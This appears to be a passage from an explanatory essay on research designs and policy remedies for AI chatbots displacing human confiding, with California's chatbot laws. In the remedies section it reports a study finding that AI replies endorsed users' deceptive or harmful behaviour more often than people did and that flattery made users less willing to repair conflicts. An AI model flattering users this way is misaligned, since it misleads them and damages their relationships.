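The direct effect of giving up AI is the difference between students who give it up and those who keep it within the 50% halls, since both groups live among the same people. Those who give it up make two more requests a month, but both groups receive the same number. The spillover is the difference between students who keep AI in the 50% halls and those in the 0% halls. Those in the 50% halls receive one more request a month because half of their neighbours have given up AI. An ordinary trial of strangers measures only the direct effect. The total effect is the difference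 between the 100% and 0% halls.

Some students in real halls would never use chatbots, like Jonas at the start. They would be the best people to study for spillover, because researchers could compare them across all three kinds of hall. If their friends' AI use has a steady effect, these students should gain about twice as much in the 100% halls as in the 50% halls. A gain more than twice as large would suggest the kind of reinforcement that can lead to a tipping point.

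The feedback itself would be much harder to detect. It would appear as an increase in requests from students who keep AI in the 50% halls, as their ties recover. With a K of 2, those students would take only about 0.06 more worries a month to people by the end of term, which is too small a change for a trial of this size to detect. The trial can show whether requests received and ties change, but researchers would still need K to estimate the feedback.

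Researchers should record requests made and received separately. Students could log each day whom they confided in and who confided in them, so that researchers can check one student's log against another's. The log should have a separate column for practical questions, because students without AI will ask one another about coursework as well as troubles. To count how many ties students kept, researchers could ask about any name a student gives at the start but not at the end, as the Dutch panel did.

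The small number of halls limits what the trial can detect. If differences between halls account for 5% of the variation in an outcome, the trial could reliably detect a direct effect of about 0.17 standard deviations or a spillover of about 0.25. Detecting a spillover of 0.1 would take about 370 halls. Adding students to each hall would help little, because students in the same hall share whatever makes it unusual. Adjusting for how sociable each student was at the start would help more. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives sample-size formulas for this kind of trial and examines how much precision the design loses if there is no spillover.

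A simpler trial might toss a coin to decide whether each student gives up AI, then compare halls that happened to have more abstainers with those that had fewer. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that spillover can be identified without two stages as long as every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. But in halls of 50, the share giving up AI would nearly always fall between 36% and 64%, so such a trial would reveal little about what happens near 0% or 100%. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) gives the example of another option, treating a third of members in some halls and two thirds in others. Every hall would then contain both abstainers and users, but the contrast between halls would be smaller.

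Several practical problems remain:

- Friendships cross between halls, so some of the effect would leak into the 0% halls and make the spillover look smaller. Halls on different campuses would reduce this.
- At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, 1,500 abstaining students would cost $960,000 a term.
- Some students would use AI anyway, as about a fifth of those who finished the two-week ban did, and sixteen weeks is a far longer test of patience. Researchers should compare students by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied.
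- Researchers may be tempted to test for spillover first and ignore it if the test finds none. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* develops methods that correct for this, because the result of the first test affects how often the second one goes wrong.

Researchers could also use the halls to test remedies instead of total abstinence. This would be cheaper and closer to anything a government or company might do. For example, some halls might get a chatbot that suggests contacting a friend, while others get the ordinary version.

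### What each remedy would change

Researchers have proposed remedies that act on different links in the loop. The table compares four of them in the average case, with habit included (λ = 1) and a starting diversion share of 20%. It shows how each remedy works and whether it still works without a loop through ties (K = 0). The size of each change is invented, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies.

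| Remedy | Assumed change | Loss of tie strength, K = 0 | Loss of tie strength, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 20% |
| Less flattering replies | Pull of AI falls by 0.2 | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| Limits on memory | Strength of habit halves | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Prompts to contact a friend | One call prompted for every three replaced | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| AI that coaches human supporters | Each answered request strengthens a tie 10% more | 12.0% | 7.2% |

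Prompts and coaching rebuild ties directly, so they help even if people don't turn to chatbots when their ties weaken. Making chatbots less flattering and shortening their memory helps ties only by reducing how much people turn to AI. If K is above zero, every remedy works somewhat better, because stronger ties then lead people to turn to AI less, which strengthens their ties further.

Less flattering replies have the most experimental support, mainly from Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial. A study by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Science* suggests that flattery may also damage relationships in a way the model doesn't include. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, quotes the study's main results. AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49% more often than people's answers did, and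 after one flattering conversation participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. A person who never apologises may lose a friend outright, rather than just see them less often. But users trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again, so companies have little commercial reason to change it.

Shi and colleagues propose several measures, one of which is for AI systems to periodically encourage users to also share their worries with a friend, a relative or a professional. The experiment in which AI helped people prepare for a difficult conversation is encouraging, but its participants already had a particular conversation in mind. People might start to skip a generic reminder at the end of every chat, as they do cookie notices. Shi and colleagues also want platforms to tell new users that their preferences may shift, and to notify them when a practical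 conversation turns into an emotional one. These notices would act earlier in the loop, at the first unplanned emotional conversation, but they depend on users wanting to change course once they know.

AI coaching for human supporters is aimed at the person giving help. The evidence is an experiment in which AI assistance made peer supporters' messages more empathetic. The experiment covered text messages between strangers online, and nobody knows how far the result applies to friends. If Jonas became better at listening, Mira would have more reason to ring him, and so would his friends who never use AI. But if she suspected that a chatbot had written his replies, she might have less reason to ring him, since his comfort matters to her partly because it comes from him.

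Limits on memory would stop a chatbot from carrying details from one emotional conversation to the next. Shi and colleagues argue that such memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. The limits would burden people who use AI because they have no one else, since they would have to explain their situation each time.

Audits of population trends could show whether the other remedies are needed, though they would not change any link in the model. Shi and colleagues want regulators to make major platforms publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support is associated with less human interaction, more loneliness or less investment in relationships. An audit that only measured these correlations would repeat the selection problem, because lonely people may use AI more to begin with. Companies often introduce features to some users before others. If they chose whole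 towns or universities at random for the early release, an auditor could compare places with and without the feature and estimate spillover as well.

### California's chatbot laws

California has gone further than most places in regulating these products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on how often they referred users to crisis services.

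One of Shi and colleagues' two criticisms of the law is that it focuses on platforms designed for companionship, while most emotional support from AI happens on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They concede that its definition is reasonably broad but want it to cover those systems explicitly. The definition is broader than their criticism implies. It covers any system with human-like responses that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people clearly use ChatGPT for more than that.

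Official readings of the law have moved toward including general-purpose chatbots. In 2025, an analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with platforms marketed as companions. By July 2026, the Assembly committee had written that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's commentary, think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) warns that companies may remain unsure which products it covers. The law therefore does not clearly exclude general-purpose chatbots, but its reach is uncertain.

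Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the law deals with what happens within a conversation, such as a missing disclosure or a dangerous reply, while path dependence builds up over months. A chatbot could follow every rule in Senate Bill 243, and its user could still shift most of their confiding to it. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement.

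Adam's Law, a second law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, comes closer to the proposed remedies, but only for children. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), chatbots open to under-18s must by default send no push notifications and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Memory across conversations must also be off by default for children under 16, but operators may leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective safeguards. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on AI for emotional support. The law also brings back independent audits, but these check only whether operators comply, and the reports stay confidential when they reach the Attorney General. The law lists only harms to the child who uses the chatbot, so it does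 not cover the loss to friends who relied on that child as a confidant.

Adults do most of the confiding in AI in the evidence so far, but they would benefit only if an operator applied the children's rules to everyone. The law allows operators to do this instead of checking ages.

The law will nonetheless create a useful comparison. From July 2027, a 17-year-old in California will have a default limit of two hours a day, while a classmate who has just turned 18 may have no limit. Comparing classmates on either side of that birthday would estimate the limit's direct effect but miss the spillover, because the two groups share the same friends. To measure the spillover, researchers would have to compare whole schools in California with schools in states without such rules, and follow students who never use chatbots as closely as those who do.
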